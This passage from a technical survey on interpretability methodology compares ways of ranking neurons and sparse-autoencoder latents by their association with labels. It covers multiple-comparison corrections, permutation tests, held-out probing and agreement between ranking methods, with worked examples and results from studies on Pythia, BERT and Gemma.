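Cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve and intersection over union (the Jaccard overlap between active and labelled examples) also passed.

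Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to rare concepts. For a simulated neuron active on 1% of inputs, removing half the labels lowered the rescaled mean difference by 0.0033. For one active on 0.1%, it fell by 0.0003, which was too small to count. Correlation fell by about 0.147 in both cases. The examples wrongly relabelled as negatives all have high activations, but there are so many other negatives that they barely raise the average activation of the group.

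Their tests hold the neuron fixed and vary the label, whereas a ranking holds the label fixed and varies the neuron. The same weakness carries over. Take a label with 1% prevalence and three neurons that are always either 0 or 1:

| Neuron is active on | Mean difference | AUC | Correlation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly the positives | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the positives and as many negatives | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
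| half of the positives | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Mean difference and AUC barely separate the exact neuron from one that is twice as broad. With 100 positives, sampling error in noisier neurons could easily reverse a difference of 0.01. Harder negatives reduce the problem because they make up a larger share of the examples that activate a broad neuron.

In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known functions, such as the output neurons of a classifier, and checked whether each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for F1, 0.76 for AUC and 0.70 for mean difference. Pooling all the neurons in one list may have lowered mean difference's score further, since this metric depends on each neuron's scale.

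Correlation failed on a sample of half top-activating inputs and half random ones, where it detected extra labels on only 60% of real units. Choosing examples by their activation can therefore make an otherwise sound metric unreliable.

### The best of many unrelated neurons

Suppose 10,000 neurons have no relation to a label, and a dataset has 100 positives and many more negatives. If each neuron has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of its mean difference is about 0.1. About 500 neurons will have a mean difference of more than two standard errors, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. The largest difference will be about four standard errors, or 0.4. If there are only 100 negatives, the largest difference is about 0.57, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.28.

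The maximum grows slowly with the number of neurons. It would be about 4.8 standard errors for the 524,288 neurons in the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues studied.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates the problem on a BERT model with random weights, which has learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which an analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found activity related to social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper averaged the model's activations over each of 300 film-review sentences and computed the correlation between sentiment and the main directions of variation in each layer. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05. The analysis deliberately left out the correction, and according to the paper, these weak correlations probably wouldn't survive it.

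### Bonferroni and false-discovery-rate correction

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 10,000 neurons, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.000005, so an association must be about 4.6 standard errors from zero to count as significant. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, but it can miss many real associations.

A researcher who wants a list of candidates may accept a few errors. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) defines the false discovery rate as the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate:

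1. Sort the p-values of all m neurons from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, where q is the acceptable rate.
3. Select the first k neurons.

With 10,000 neurons and q = 0.05, the limit for the 100th smallest p-value is 0.0005. If 100 neurons have p-values at or below it, the procedure selects at least those 100, and we would expect about five of them to be chance findings.

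*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) compares the options in a simulation of 20 input features, five of which had really changed. Power is the chance of detecting a real change:

| Correction | False discovery rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Bonferroni | 0.001 | 0.61 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.05 | 0.91 |

The power lost with the Bonferroni correction depends on how strong the real effects are, so these figures don't transfer directly to neurons. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or positively dependent, which may not be true of tests on neurons in the same layer.

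### Shuffled labels

Both corrections need accurate p-values, and the usual formulas can be badly wrong for units that are rarely active. For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 examples have the label, and 10,000 SAE latents unrelated to it are each active on 10 examples. About one of these latents will have three of its ten activations on positives by chance. Its mean difference will be about nine standard errors, while the largest we would expect among 10,000 latents with normally distributed activations is about four.

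Shuffling the labels, as in the earlier check on estimates of mutual information, avoids this assumption:

1. Compute every neuron's score with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels, recompute every score, and record the highest absolute value.
3. Repeat the second step, for example 1,000 times.
4. Keep the neurons whose real score exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

The maximum accounts for correlation between neurons. If a layer contains many near-copies, the maxima are lower than they would be for the same number of independent neurons, whereas the Bonferroni correction counts every copy as a separate test.

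For mean difference, the maximum in each shuffle would usually come from the neurons with the largest scale, which would make the threshold too high for the others. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for finding informative features of nucleotide sequences, avoids this type of problem by converting scores to p-values and recording the smallest p-value in each shuffle. It ranks each feature's values once and computes the AUC of every feature for all 100,000 shuffles with one matrix product.

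Testing each neuron separately requires many more shuffles. The standard formula, which *Excess Separability* (2026) uses, is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that score at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}.$$

With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. Passing a Bonferroni threshold of 0.000005 takes at least 199,999 shuffles.

Each shuffle has to repeat every step that used the labels. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) studies a direction in activation space that orders 75 social roles from small-scale to large-scale. The evidence for the ordering looked strong when the direction stayed fixed and only the labels changed, but it was weaker when each shuffle rebuilt the direction. For an L1 probe, the repeated steps include choosing the penalty strength. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) repeats that choice in one of its tests, which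 means 1,000 shuffles take a lot of computation. It also relabels all examples from the same scenario together. Tokens from the same passage should also be relabeled together if they share a label, because shuffling them individually would make the dataset look larger than it is.

Even a complete shuffle of the labels gives valid results for scores such as Lasso coefficients only if no feature carries any signal, as *SeqMaestro* points out. Shuffling shows how large an irrelevant neuron's coefficient can get when every neuron is irrelevant. It doesn't cover the case in Zhao and Yu's example, where an irrelevant neuron gets a weight because it compensates for the shrunken weights of relevant ones.

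A randomly initialised network is a stricter comparison for some claims. Random weights still pass on information about the words in a text, so a neuron in such a network can be associated with a label far more strongly than chance would explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes these associations as the harder cases, because no correction for multiple tests removes them. Shuffling the labels tests whether a neuron is associated with the label, while using a random network with the same architecture tests whether training is responsible for the association.

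### Controls on neurons and SAE latents

Recent studies apply several of these controls to SAE latents. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) proposes a method for comparing groups of texts, such as survey answers from the treatment and control groups of an experiment. The method records whether each of about 10,000 latents is active in each text and tests the difference in means between the groups. It limits the probability of k or more false positives, which is less strict than Bonferroni when k is above 1. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) applies Benjamini–Hochberg to tests of each latent's importance for a task.

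*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs, which are synthetic columns that imitate the correlations among the latents but have no link to the label beyond what the real latents explain. It trains an L1 probe on both sets of columns and scores each latent by its absolute weight minus that of its knockoff. An irrelevant latent's score is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many large positive ones come from irrelevant latents. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of the 512 most active latents of a small Pythia model for sentiment.

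Enkhbayar's results don't support the conclusion that about 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal. The method limits false selections but not misses, and it selects latents that add information beyond all the others, so it can reject an informative latent that has close substitutes. The guarantee on false selections also assumes that the knockoffs imitate the latents accurately. Enkhbayar generates them from a normal distribution, which is a poor match for latents that are often exactly zero.

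Another approach is to test a score on units known to be meaningless. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures enrichment, the ratio of a token's frequency when a latent is active to its overall frequency. A threshold of four rejected all 16 artificial latents, including random directions and scrambled copies, but the paper acknowledges that this set was limited. Ratios are unreliable for rare labels. If a token makes up 0.1% of text and an unrelated latent is active 100 times, a single chance match gives an enrichment of ten. About one such latent in ten would have a match, so it is sensible to also require a minimum number of matches.

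The simplest control is to test the chosen neurons on fresh examples, as *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) does with SAE latents from a physics model. Splitting the data can leave the test about as sensitive as before. With 100 positives and a standard deviation of 1, a Bonferroni test of 10,000 neurons requires a gap of about 0.46. Choosing 20 neurons on half the data and testing only those on the other half requires about 0.43, because the smaller number of tests makes up for the larger standard error. The second half also gives a fair estimate of each gap.

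### Significance and strength

Even after correcting for multiple tests, a very weak association can be statistically significant in a large dataset. Gurnee and colleagues' part-of-speech dataset has 281,044 tokens. If the tokens were independent, a correlation of 0.009 would pass the Bonferroni threshold for 10,000 neurons. For a balanced label and normally distributed activations, that correlation corresponds to an AUC of about 0.505. With this many tokens, a great many neurons could be significant but nearly useless for prediction.

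Conversely, a neuron with a gap of 0.8 standard deviations has an AUC of 0.71, but with 20 positives the gap is only about 3.6 standard errors, too small to pass the same threshold. A confidence interval for the AUC or correlation on held-out data distinguishes the two cases, because it would be narrow and near the value for no association for the first neuron, and wide for the second.

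## Experiments that test rankings by prediction on held-out data

The usual test of a ranking is how well its top neurons predict the label on new examples. In a comparison covering more than 100 labels, average F1 differed by only 0.02 at most between mean difference, the F-statistic, mutual information and L1 coefficients. For very small sets of neurons, the best score varies across other experiments and depends partly on the classifier used in the test.

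### The standard test

The test has four steps:

1. Split the labelled examples into a training set and a test set.
2. Score and rank the neurons using the training set only.
3. Keep the top k neurons and train a new probe on them, again using the training set.
4. Measure the probe's F1, accuracy or AUC on the test set.

Using the test examples to choose the neurons inflates the test result. In the earlier example of 10,000 neurons unrelated to a label, with 100 positives and 100 negatives, the top-ranked neuron has an AUC of about 0.66 on those 200 examples by chance, but 0.5 on new ones.

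Step 3 uses a new probe because the weights of a classifier trained on all the neurons were fitted with the other neurons present. Blicharz and Grunwald tested this on detecting AI-written text, using 45 to 62 of BERT's 9,216 neurons (hidden dimensions). A probe retrained on those neurons alone was 0.4 to 4.7 percentage points more accurate than the original probe with every other neuron fixed at its average.

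A low score doesn't always mean that the ranking is poor, because the information may be spread over many neurons. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found that sparse probes did badly at recognising particular prefixes and suffixes, although a probe on all the neurons did fairly well. They suggest that dedicated neurons are unnecessary here because the token's embedding already contains the information. An exact search for the best set of k neurons can help to separate the two explanations, because if even that set predicts poorly, no ranking could have done better.

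### The comparison on Pythia models

The most detailed comparison of the scores is still the one that Gurnee and colleagues published in 2023. They used seven Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and labels ranging from parts of speech to programming languages. For every model, label and layer, each method chose between one and eight neurons, and the team trained a new logistic regression probe on them. The table shows F1 on held-out data, averaged over models and labels, using the best layer for each combination:

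| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 8 | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 coefficients | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Mean difference gives a higher F1 than L1 with one or two neurons, but a lower F1 with three or more. We would expect this if univariate scores choose neurons with overlapping information. Going from one neuron to eight raises F1 by 0.058 with mean difference and by 0.088 with L1. L1's lower score with one neuron also makes sense. A neuron's coefficient reflects what it adds to the other neurons in the probe, so the neuron with the largest coefficient may not be the best one to use alone.

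The team describes the top methods as always within 1% of each other. That is true of L1 and optimal sparse probing at k = 8, but mean difference is 1.6 points lower and mutual information 2 points lower. A gain of 1.6 points is unlikely to justify a method that takes more than 25 times as long if a researcher wants a few candidates to inspect, but the extra eight seconds of selection time are negligible for a detector that will run on a large amount of text.

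The F-statistic and mean difference give the same results except at k = 2, where they differ by 0.001. This may be partly because a neuron that strongly detects a label tends to have both a large difference in means and a high correlation, so it ranks near the top under both methods. Equal F1 doesn't show that the two methods chose the same neurons, since different neurons can predict a label equally well.

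The table has no row for correlation, but correlation would choose the same neurons as the F-statistic because all the labels are yes/no. The table also omits adaptive thresholding, so it doesn't show how that method compares with the others.

### What the filter and the averages hide

Every method selected from the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest mean difference, except optimal sparse probing, which selected from the top 50. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the neurons this filter removed.

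The filter probably also helped the random baseline. Gurnee and colleagues applied it in all their experiments, so the "random" neurons appear to come from the same 1,024. If a fraction $p$ of examples have the label, a probe that always answers yes has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, which would average about 0.33 over these labels. A probe on one random neuron reached 0.573. They conclude that even random neurons contain substantial information about the labels, but some of the gap between 0.33 and 0.573 may come from the filter and from using the best layer.

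Using the score from the best layer overstates every method's performance. If a method were equally good in all 32 layers of a model, and each F1 had a random error of 0.01, the highest of the 32 would be about 0.02 too high. The effect is larger for methods whose results vary more from layer to layer, such as random selection, which has a new chance of picking a good neuron in every layer. Choosing the layer on a separate validation set would remove this bias.

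The averages also don't show how the methods differ between labels. A difference of 1.6 points could mean that L1 is slightly better for almost every label, or that it is 16 points better for a tenth of them and no different for the rest. The table has neither results for each label nor error bars, so readers can't tell which is true, or whether differences of 0.001 or 0.002 are real.

In the table, optimal sparse probing at k = 1 has an F1 no higher than that of mean difference, even though it searches its 50 candidates for the neuron with the lowest training loss. This comparison is useful despite the filter, because it suggests that choosing more carefully among those 50 would help little on average. Any large improvement would have to come from neurons that the filter removed, or from combinations of neurons.

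Between 11% and 50% of the examples are positive, depending on the dataset, so the results don't show which score works best for much rarer labels. The order of the neurons can change when only 1% of examples are positive.

### Rankings crossed with classifiers

Many studies test a ranking with the same type of classifier that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov argue that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier. To separate them, they combined each ranking with two classifiers:

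- The linear classifier gives each neuron a weight.
- The Gaussian classifier models the activations with a multivariate normal distribution and chooses the label under which the observed activations are most likely.

Each classifier also provides a ranking. The linear ranking sorts neurons by absolute weight. The Gaussian ranking starts with the neuron that gives the best classifier on its own, then repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves the classifier. The third ranking is mean difference, which needs no classifier. The team also tested the reverse of each ranking and a random order, for seven in total.

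They tested these combinations on multilingual BERT, using grammatical attributes such as tense and gender in nine languages. With three layers for each attribute, there were 156 cases, which fell into three patterns:

| Pattern | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard (almost half the cases) | All three rankings beat random order, and random order beats all the reversed rankings |
| Gaussian classifier ahead | Beyond a certain number of neurons, it does better with a random or reversed ranking than the linear classifier does with its own ranking |
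| Linear classifier ahead | It does better with a random or reversed ranking than the Gaussian classifier does with its own ranking |

In about half the cases, a good classifier with a deliberately bad ranking could therefore beat a weaker classifier with a supposedly good one. Comparing the two complete methods by accuracy would have favoured the wrong ranking, so researchers have to keep the classifier the same when they compare rankings.

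Even then, the choice of classifier affects which neurons look useful. In the earlier example, a neuron's activation is close to −2 or +2 on positives and close to 0 on negatives. A linear probe on this neuron reaches at most 75% accuracy. A Gaussian classifier that estimates a separate spread for each class would reach about 98%, because it can predict the positive class whenever the activation is far from zero. A ranking by mutual information would therefore look much better with the second classifier.

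When Antverg and Belinkov kept the classifier the same, the Gaussian, linear and mean-difference rankings usually did better than random order, which did better than the reversed rankings, so each ranking tends to put informative neurons first. The best ranking depended on the number of neurons. The linear classifier was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own on small sets, but its own ranking was better on larger sets. Mean difference gave decent results but usually did worse than the other two.

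The team offers two explanations for the change with size. The Gaussian method tries every neuron when choosing the first one, but it considers a shrinking share of the possible sets as it adds more. It also misjudges neurons whose activations are far from normally distributed, so it may leave out informative ones.

### Control tasks

A probe can also reach high accuracy by memorising words. A probe for nouns could learn that "cat" and "table" are nouns without using any general information about nouns, and still do well on a test set containing the same words. This problem is worse for function words, such as pronouns and determiners, because there are few of them and they occur often.

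A control task (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can memorise. It gives each distinct word a random label, so "cat" might always be labelled yes and "table" no. A probe can only predict these labels by recognising the words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task, while another scores 92% and 70%. The first is more accurate, but the second has a selectivity of 22 points instead of 5, so its result is better evidence that the neurons contain the grammatical information.

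Antverg and Belinkov found that the Gaussian classifier predicted better than the linear one in most of the part-of-speech cases. But beyond a certain number of neurons, the linear classifier was more selective with every ranking. They conclude that the Gaussian classifier succeeds partly by memorising, so its success is weak evidence of a ranking's quality.

Control tasks work only if the same words appear in both training and test data. If the label applies to whole texts and each text appears once, a random label can't be predicted on the test set, so control accuracy stays at chance however much the probe has memorised. For token labels, a simpler check is to put different words in the training and test sets. A probe that relies on recognising individual words will then fail.

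### Does the test favour rankings made by classifiers?

Fan and colleagues raise a related objection. They argue that testing neurons with a classifier favours rankings that also come from a classifier. Their example uses part-of-speech labels in BERT, with a linear classifier trained without any penalty. The table shows its average accuracy over all the labels and layers:

| Ranking | 30 neurons | 50 neurons | 70 neurons | 100 neurons |
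|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Mean difference | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Lasso | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Ridge | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The rankings from classifiers perform better, but most of the advantage comes from ridge. Lasso beats mean difference by only 0.01 with 30 or 50 neurons and ties with it with more neurons. One possible reason is that fewer than 100 neurons have non-zero Lasso weights, so neurons tied at zero fill the rest of the top 100. Mean difference may also have been at a disadvantage if the code used the paper's signed formula, which ranks negatively associated neurons last.

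Whether the higher accuracy of ridge is a bias depends on the researcher's goal. Ridge selects neurons that predict the label well together, and the test measures how well they do this. That is the right test for building a small probe. It is less suitable for finding neurons that respond to the concept, because suppressors also raise accuracy.

Small sets of neurons are better for telling rankings apart, because a large set contains so much information that even a poor ranking does well. A set of 100 random neurons reaches 92% accuracy, 6 points below ridge, while a set of 30 is 14 points below. In the Pythia results, the gap between mean difference and random neurons also shrinks as the set grows, from 0.26 at k = 1 to 0.14 at k = 8.

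### Conflicting results for small sets

Two studies had opposite results for very small sets. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, compared mean difference with L1 coefficients, which they regarded as the two best methods from the Pythia comparison. L1 was better for small k, and mean difference generally overtook it between k = 5 and k = 10. In the Pythia comparison, mean difference was better until L1 overtook it at k = 3.

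The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Gurnee and colleagues | Mueller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Mostly real documents | Sentences generated from a grammar |
| Labels | More than 100, in ten collections | Values of four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain |
| Units | MLP neurons | Dimensions of a layer's output, or units that an SAE derives from them |
| Layer | Best layer for each label | One middle layer for most tests |
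| L1 probe trained on | 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference | The full activation vector |
| Classes | Weighted equally | Balanced by discarding examples |

The choice of layer could explain why mean difference does worse at small k in the second study. If mean difference ranks a bad neuron first because its activations are very large, a probe with k = 1 fails in that layer. This failure wouldn't show in the Pythia comparison as long as another layer gave a good result, but it counts in full when only one layer is used. A probe with ten neurons is less affected because it can still use the other nine.

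The filter could matter too. Without it, L1 can select neurons that rank low by mean difference but may still predict the label well because their spread is very small.

Another possible cause is that Mueller and colleagues deliberately made some concepts occur together. For example, they could make sentences about science more likely to have positive sentiment in the training data, while keeping the concepts independent in the test data. Suppose science and positive sentiment each occur in half of the training sentences and have a correlation of 0.9. Two neurons both have a standard deviation of 0.5 around their averages:

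| Neuron responds to | Gap for its own concept | Gap for "science" in training | Least-squares weight for "science" | Gap for "science" in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 2 | 2 | 0.26 | 2 |
| Positive sentiment | 3 | 2.7 | 0.13 | 0 |

Mean difference ranks the sentiment neuron first, although that neuron is useless on the test data. A classifier trained on both neurons gives the science neuron twice as much weight, because the sentiment neuron adds little once the science neuron is present. A weak L1 penalty would have a similar effect, which would give L1 an advantage when only one neuron is allowed. The advantage would shrink once the set is large enough to include both.

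These explanations cover L1's lead for small sets, but not why mean difference overtakes it for larger ones. Zero weights are a plausible reason. If the L1 probe uses only six neurons, the other four in its top ten come from neurons tied at zero, which mean difference can still rank meaningfully. Counting the non-zero weights would test this, and finding far more than ten would rule it out.

The results on BERT don't resolve the conflict, because Fan and colleagues tested no sets smaller than 30 neurons. For choosing one or two neurons, it is safest to take the top 20 from each score rather than rely on either one, train a one-neuron probe on every candidate, and pick those that predict best on a validation set. This requires at most 40 small probes.

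### L1 compared with selection by AUC

Blicharz and Grunwald compared L1 selection with a univariate method based on AUC. They trained a separate detector for each of six language models, using human texts and texts written by that model. The L1 method kept every neuron with a non-zero weight. The AUC method kept neurons with an AUC above 0.7 or below 0.3 that also passed a Bonferroni-corrected significance test.

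They report a Jaccard overlap of only 0.05 to 0.19 and conclude that the methods chose largely different neurons. However, Jaccard overlap is necessarily low when one set is much larger than the other. If a set of 74 neurons lies entirely inside a set of 491, the overlap is still only 0.15. The last column of this table estimates the share of L1's neurons that the AUC method also chose, calculated from the average set sizes and overlaps:

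| Texts written by | Neurons chosen by AUC | Neurons chosen by L1 | Jaccard overlap | Share of L1's neurons also chosen by AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 491 | 74 | 0.13 | 86% |
| GPT-2 | 86 | 85 | 0.10 | 18% |
| MPT | 784 | 61 | 0.05 | 71% |
| Mistral | 238 | 58 | 0.15 | 66% |
| LLaMA | 308 | 64 | 0.14 | 71% |
| Cohere | 38 | 72 | 0.19 | 24% |

For four of the six models, about two thirds or more of the neurons L1 selected also have a high AUC. In these models, L1 mostly selected a small subset of the high-AUC neurons, as we would expect if it dropped neurons with overlapping information. The two methods selected mainly different neurons only for GPT-2 and Cohere.

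The team judged which set was better by fixing some neurons at their average values and measuring how much accuracy the full probe lost. They are inconsistent about which neurons they fixed. They first write that they fixed all neurons outside the selected set, so a small loss would mean the selected neurons are sufficient on their own. They later describe the losses as the result of removing the selected neurons.

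Two other results in the paper show that the second description is the right one. The losses for L1 are identical, for all six models, to those in a separate experiment that removed the selected neurons. The paper also includes an experiment that fixed everything outside a slightly smaller L1 set, and the accuracies there imply much larger losses:

| Texts written by | Loss when fixing AUC's neurons | Loss when fixing L1's neurons | Loss when fixing all neurons outside the smaller L1 set |
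|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.02 | 0.03 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 8.2 |
| MPT | 6.90 | 0.05 | 7.5 |
| Mistral | 0.52 | 0.10 | 4.6 |
| LLaMA | 0.55 | 0.11 | 3.7 |
| Cohere | 0.28 | 1.06 | 8.4 |

(All losses are in percentage points.)

A small loss shows that the full probe hardly needed the selected neurons, because thousands of others contain similar information. Blicharz and Grunwald instead take the small losses as evidence that L1 performs as well as AUC, or better, with far fewer neurons. The larger losses for AUC are unsurprising when its set is 4 to 13 times as large as L1's. For GPT-2, where the sets are almost the same size, both losses are close to zero.

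A fair comparison would require retraining a probe on the same number of neurons from each method, but the team retrained probes only on neurons chosen by L1. Probes retrained on the most stable L1 neurons reached 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for probes using all 9,216 neurons. A small L1 set can therefore predict well, but these results don't establish whether it predicts better than an AUC set of the same size. The accuracies for the L1 neurons may also be slightly too high, because the test texts had some influence on which neurons counted as stable. A neuron counted as stable if L1 chose it in at least 12 of 15 training runs, and every text was in the training data for 12 of the 15 runs.

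### Prediction on new kinds of data

A random split tests whether a ranking works on new examples of the same kind. A harder test is to change the source of the data. Blicharz and Grunwald grouped 11 language models into five families and chose neurons using four of them. They then tested the probe on texts from the fifth family, which had played no part in the selection or the training:

| Family left out | Neurons chosen | Accuracy with chosen neurons | Accuracy with all neurons |
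|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 119 | 76.3% | 88.6% |
| GPT | 91 | 88.8% | 98.2% |
| LLaMA | 125 | 93.7% | 99.7% |
| Mistral | 106 | 85.6% | 96.6% |
| MPT | 110 | 85.7% | 99.1% |

The team's summary is that the chosen neurons keep 86% to 94% of the full probe's accuracy. This makes the neurons look better than they are, because guessing already gives 50% if half the texts are human. Of the full probe's accuracy above 50%, the chosen neurons keep between 68% (for Cohere) and 88% (for LLaMA). The experiment didn't compare them with random neurons, so it is unclear how much of this is due to the ranking. A random set of more than 90 neurons might also do well.

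Mueller and colleagues tested correlation under a similar change. They chose the single unit with the highest absolute correlation with a label on training data in which two concepts occurred together, then measured its correlation with the label on 1,007 test sentences in which the concepts were independent. A linear probe trained on all the dimensions did substantially better than the best single unit until the correlation between the concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. They recommend supervised probes when the researcher knows which concept to look for.

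### Predicting labels from SAE latents

The same test works for SAE latents. SAEBench chooses latents by mean difference, but Mueller and colleagues used L1 coefficients because these had worked better for small sets of latents. They measured the correlation between the probe's output and the label, and added latents until this correlation stopped improving much.

For most types of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, it took about ten latents to recover most of the performance of a probe on the full activation vector. One latent was often not enough, even for simple concepts such as tense. The team's other measurements also suggest that each concept was spread across several latents, although most latents responded to only one concept.

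Latents from Top-K SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input, predicted the labels better than the same number of dimensions from the layer's output. Latents from ReLU SAEs, which remove negative values and penalise large activations, did not, and their results were still improving with 10 to 50 latents. A likely reason is that the ReLU SAEs were not very sparse. On Gemma, only about half of their latents were zero for a typical input, compared with more than 99% for the Top-K SAEs.

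More accurate reconstruction did not make SAE latents better for small probes. The ReLU SAEs captured about 99% of the variance in Gemma's activations, and the Top-K SAEs only 78%. A researcher choosing an SAE for small probes should test its latents on labels directly.

The advantage over a layer's raw output doesn't necessarily extend to MLP neurons, which did at least as well as transcoders in the comparisons by Shabalin and Piotrowski. Model size may also matter. The layer's own dimensions did much better in Pythia-70M than in Gemma, perhaps because ten dimensions are a larger share of the layer's 512 in Pythia-70M.

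Mueller and colleagues trained these probes on balanced classes, so the results don't show how many latents a probe needs for a rare label.

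## Agreement between methods and stability across samples

Mean difference, Lasso and elastic net tend to select many of the same neurons, while other methods overlap with them much less. This overlap is weak evidence that the neurons are the right ones, because the three methods are closely related. The neurons that an L1 probe selects can change substantially from one sample to another, especially when there are few examples and many candidate neurons.

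### Two voting measures

Fan and colleagues wanted to compare rankings without training a classifier on the chosen neurons. They treat each ranking method as a voter, on the hypothesis that neurons found by several methods are more informative than the rest. They use two measures:

- Average overlap is the Jaccard overlap between a method's top s neurons and another method's top s, averaged over all the other methods.
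- NeuronVote takes order into account. Each of the other methods gives s points to its first neuron, s − 1 to its second, and so on. The s neurons with the most points form a consensus list, and the score is the Jaccard overlap between that list and the method's own.

Suppose three methods each list their top three neurons:

| Method | First | Second | Third | Average overlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
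| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A and B share two of four distinct neurons (0.5), and A and C share one of five (0.2), so A's average overlap is 0.35. To compute A's NeuronVote, we count the points from B and C. Neuron 1 gets five points, neuron 5 gets three and neuron 2 gets two, so these three form the consensus list, and A has two of them. Neuron 5 is on the list even though only C chose it, because C ranked it first.

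Both measures depend on which methods are included. If a fourth method produced the same list as C, C's average overlap would rise to 0.47 and A's would fall to 0.30, even though neither list would have changed.

### How much six methods agree on BERT

Fan and colleagues compared six methods on part-of-speech labels, using three layers of BERT with 768 neurons each. One method, which they call IoU, marks a neuron as active on a token when its activation exceeds a threshold, then scores the neuron by the Jaccard overlap between the active tokens and the labelled ones. The table shows averages over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons. The third column converts average overlap into the approximate share of a list that two methods have in common, using $2J/(1+J)$ for a Jaccard overlap of J:

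| Method | Average overlap | Share of list in common | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.269 | 42% | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 41% | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 39% | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 30% | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 27% | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 16% | 0.169 |
| Random order | 0.021 | 4% | 0.021 |

The paper's abstract states that ranking methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but this figure comes from the most similar pairs and doesn't describe the six methods as a group. Mean difference and elastic net overlapped by up to 66%, elastic net and Lasso by up to 64%, and mean difference and Lasso by 55%. Ridge overlapped with other methods by at most 29%. The averages in the table are lower than 60% because they include the dissimilar pairs and all three layers.

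The pairwise percentages are probably Jaccard overlaps too, although the paper's formula for them is a plain intersection. Two random lists of these sizes would share 3.9% of their neurons on average, but their Jaccard overlap would be only 2.0%, which fits the paper's figure of less than 3% for random order. If the percentages are Jaccard overlaps, 66% means that the two lists share about 80% of their neurons.

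The 55% overlap also suggests that the code ranked neurons by absolute mean difference rather than by the paper's signed formula. If about half of the Lasso's neurons had negative weights, a signed ranking could hardly contain more than half of the Lasso's list.

Agreement also depends on the layer. Between layers 6 and 12 of BERT, NeuronVote fell from 0.545 to 0.395 for Lasso but only from 0.550 to 0.515 for mean difference. In the last layers of two related models, RoBERTa and XLM-R, ridge came second to mean difference, ahead of Lasso and elastic net. Fan and colleagues suggest that neurons in these layers are highly correlated. This could explain Lasso's lower agreement, since among near-identical neurons Lasso may easily select different ones from another method.

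### Does agreement show that a ranking is correct?

Fan and colleagues conclude that mean difference is the most reliable method, partly because it agrees with methods that work differently. But three of the six methods compared (Lasso, ridge and elastic net) are the same linear classifier with different penalties, so two of the five comparisons for each of them are with closely related methods. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" and lower the score of a method that finds different neurons, and they recommend using a diverse set of methods and looking at each pair separately.

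Being related to other voters doesn't guarantee a high score, since ridge is related to them and did not score high. Mean difference also came first without belonging to the classifier family. However, it is not fully independent of the Lasso. On raw activations, the neuron with the largest mean difference is also the first to enter an L1 probe, so we would expect the two lists to overlap even if neither found the neurons a researcher wanted.

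Ridge ranked only fourth by average overlap, but its neurons gave the most accurate probes in the same paper. A researcher who used consensus to choose a ranking for a small probe would therefore not have chosen Ridge. Agreement could also be high because all the methods detect the same confounding property of the data.

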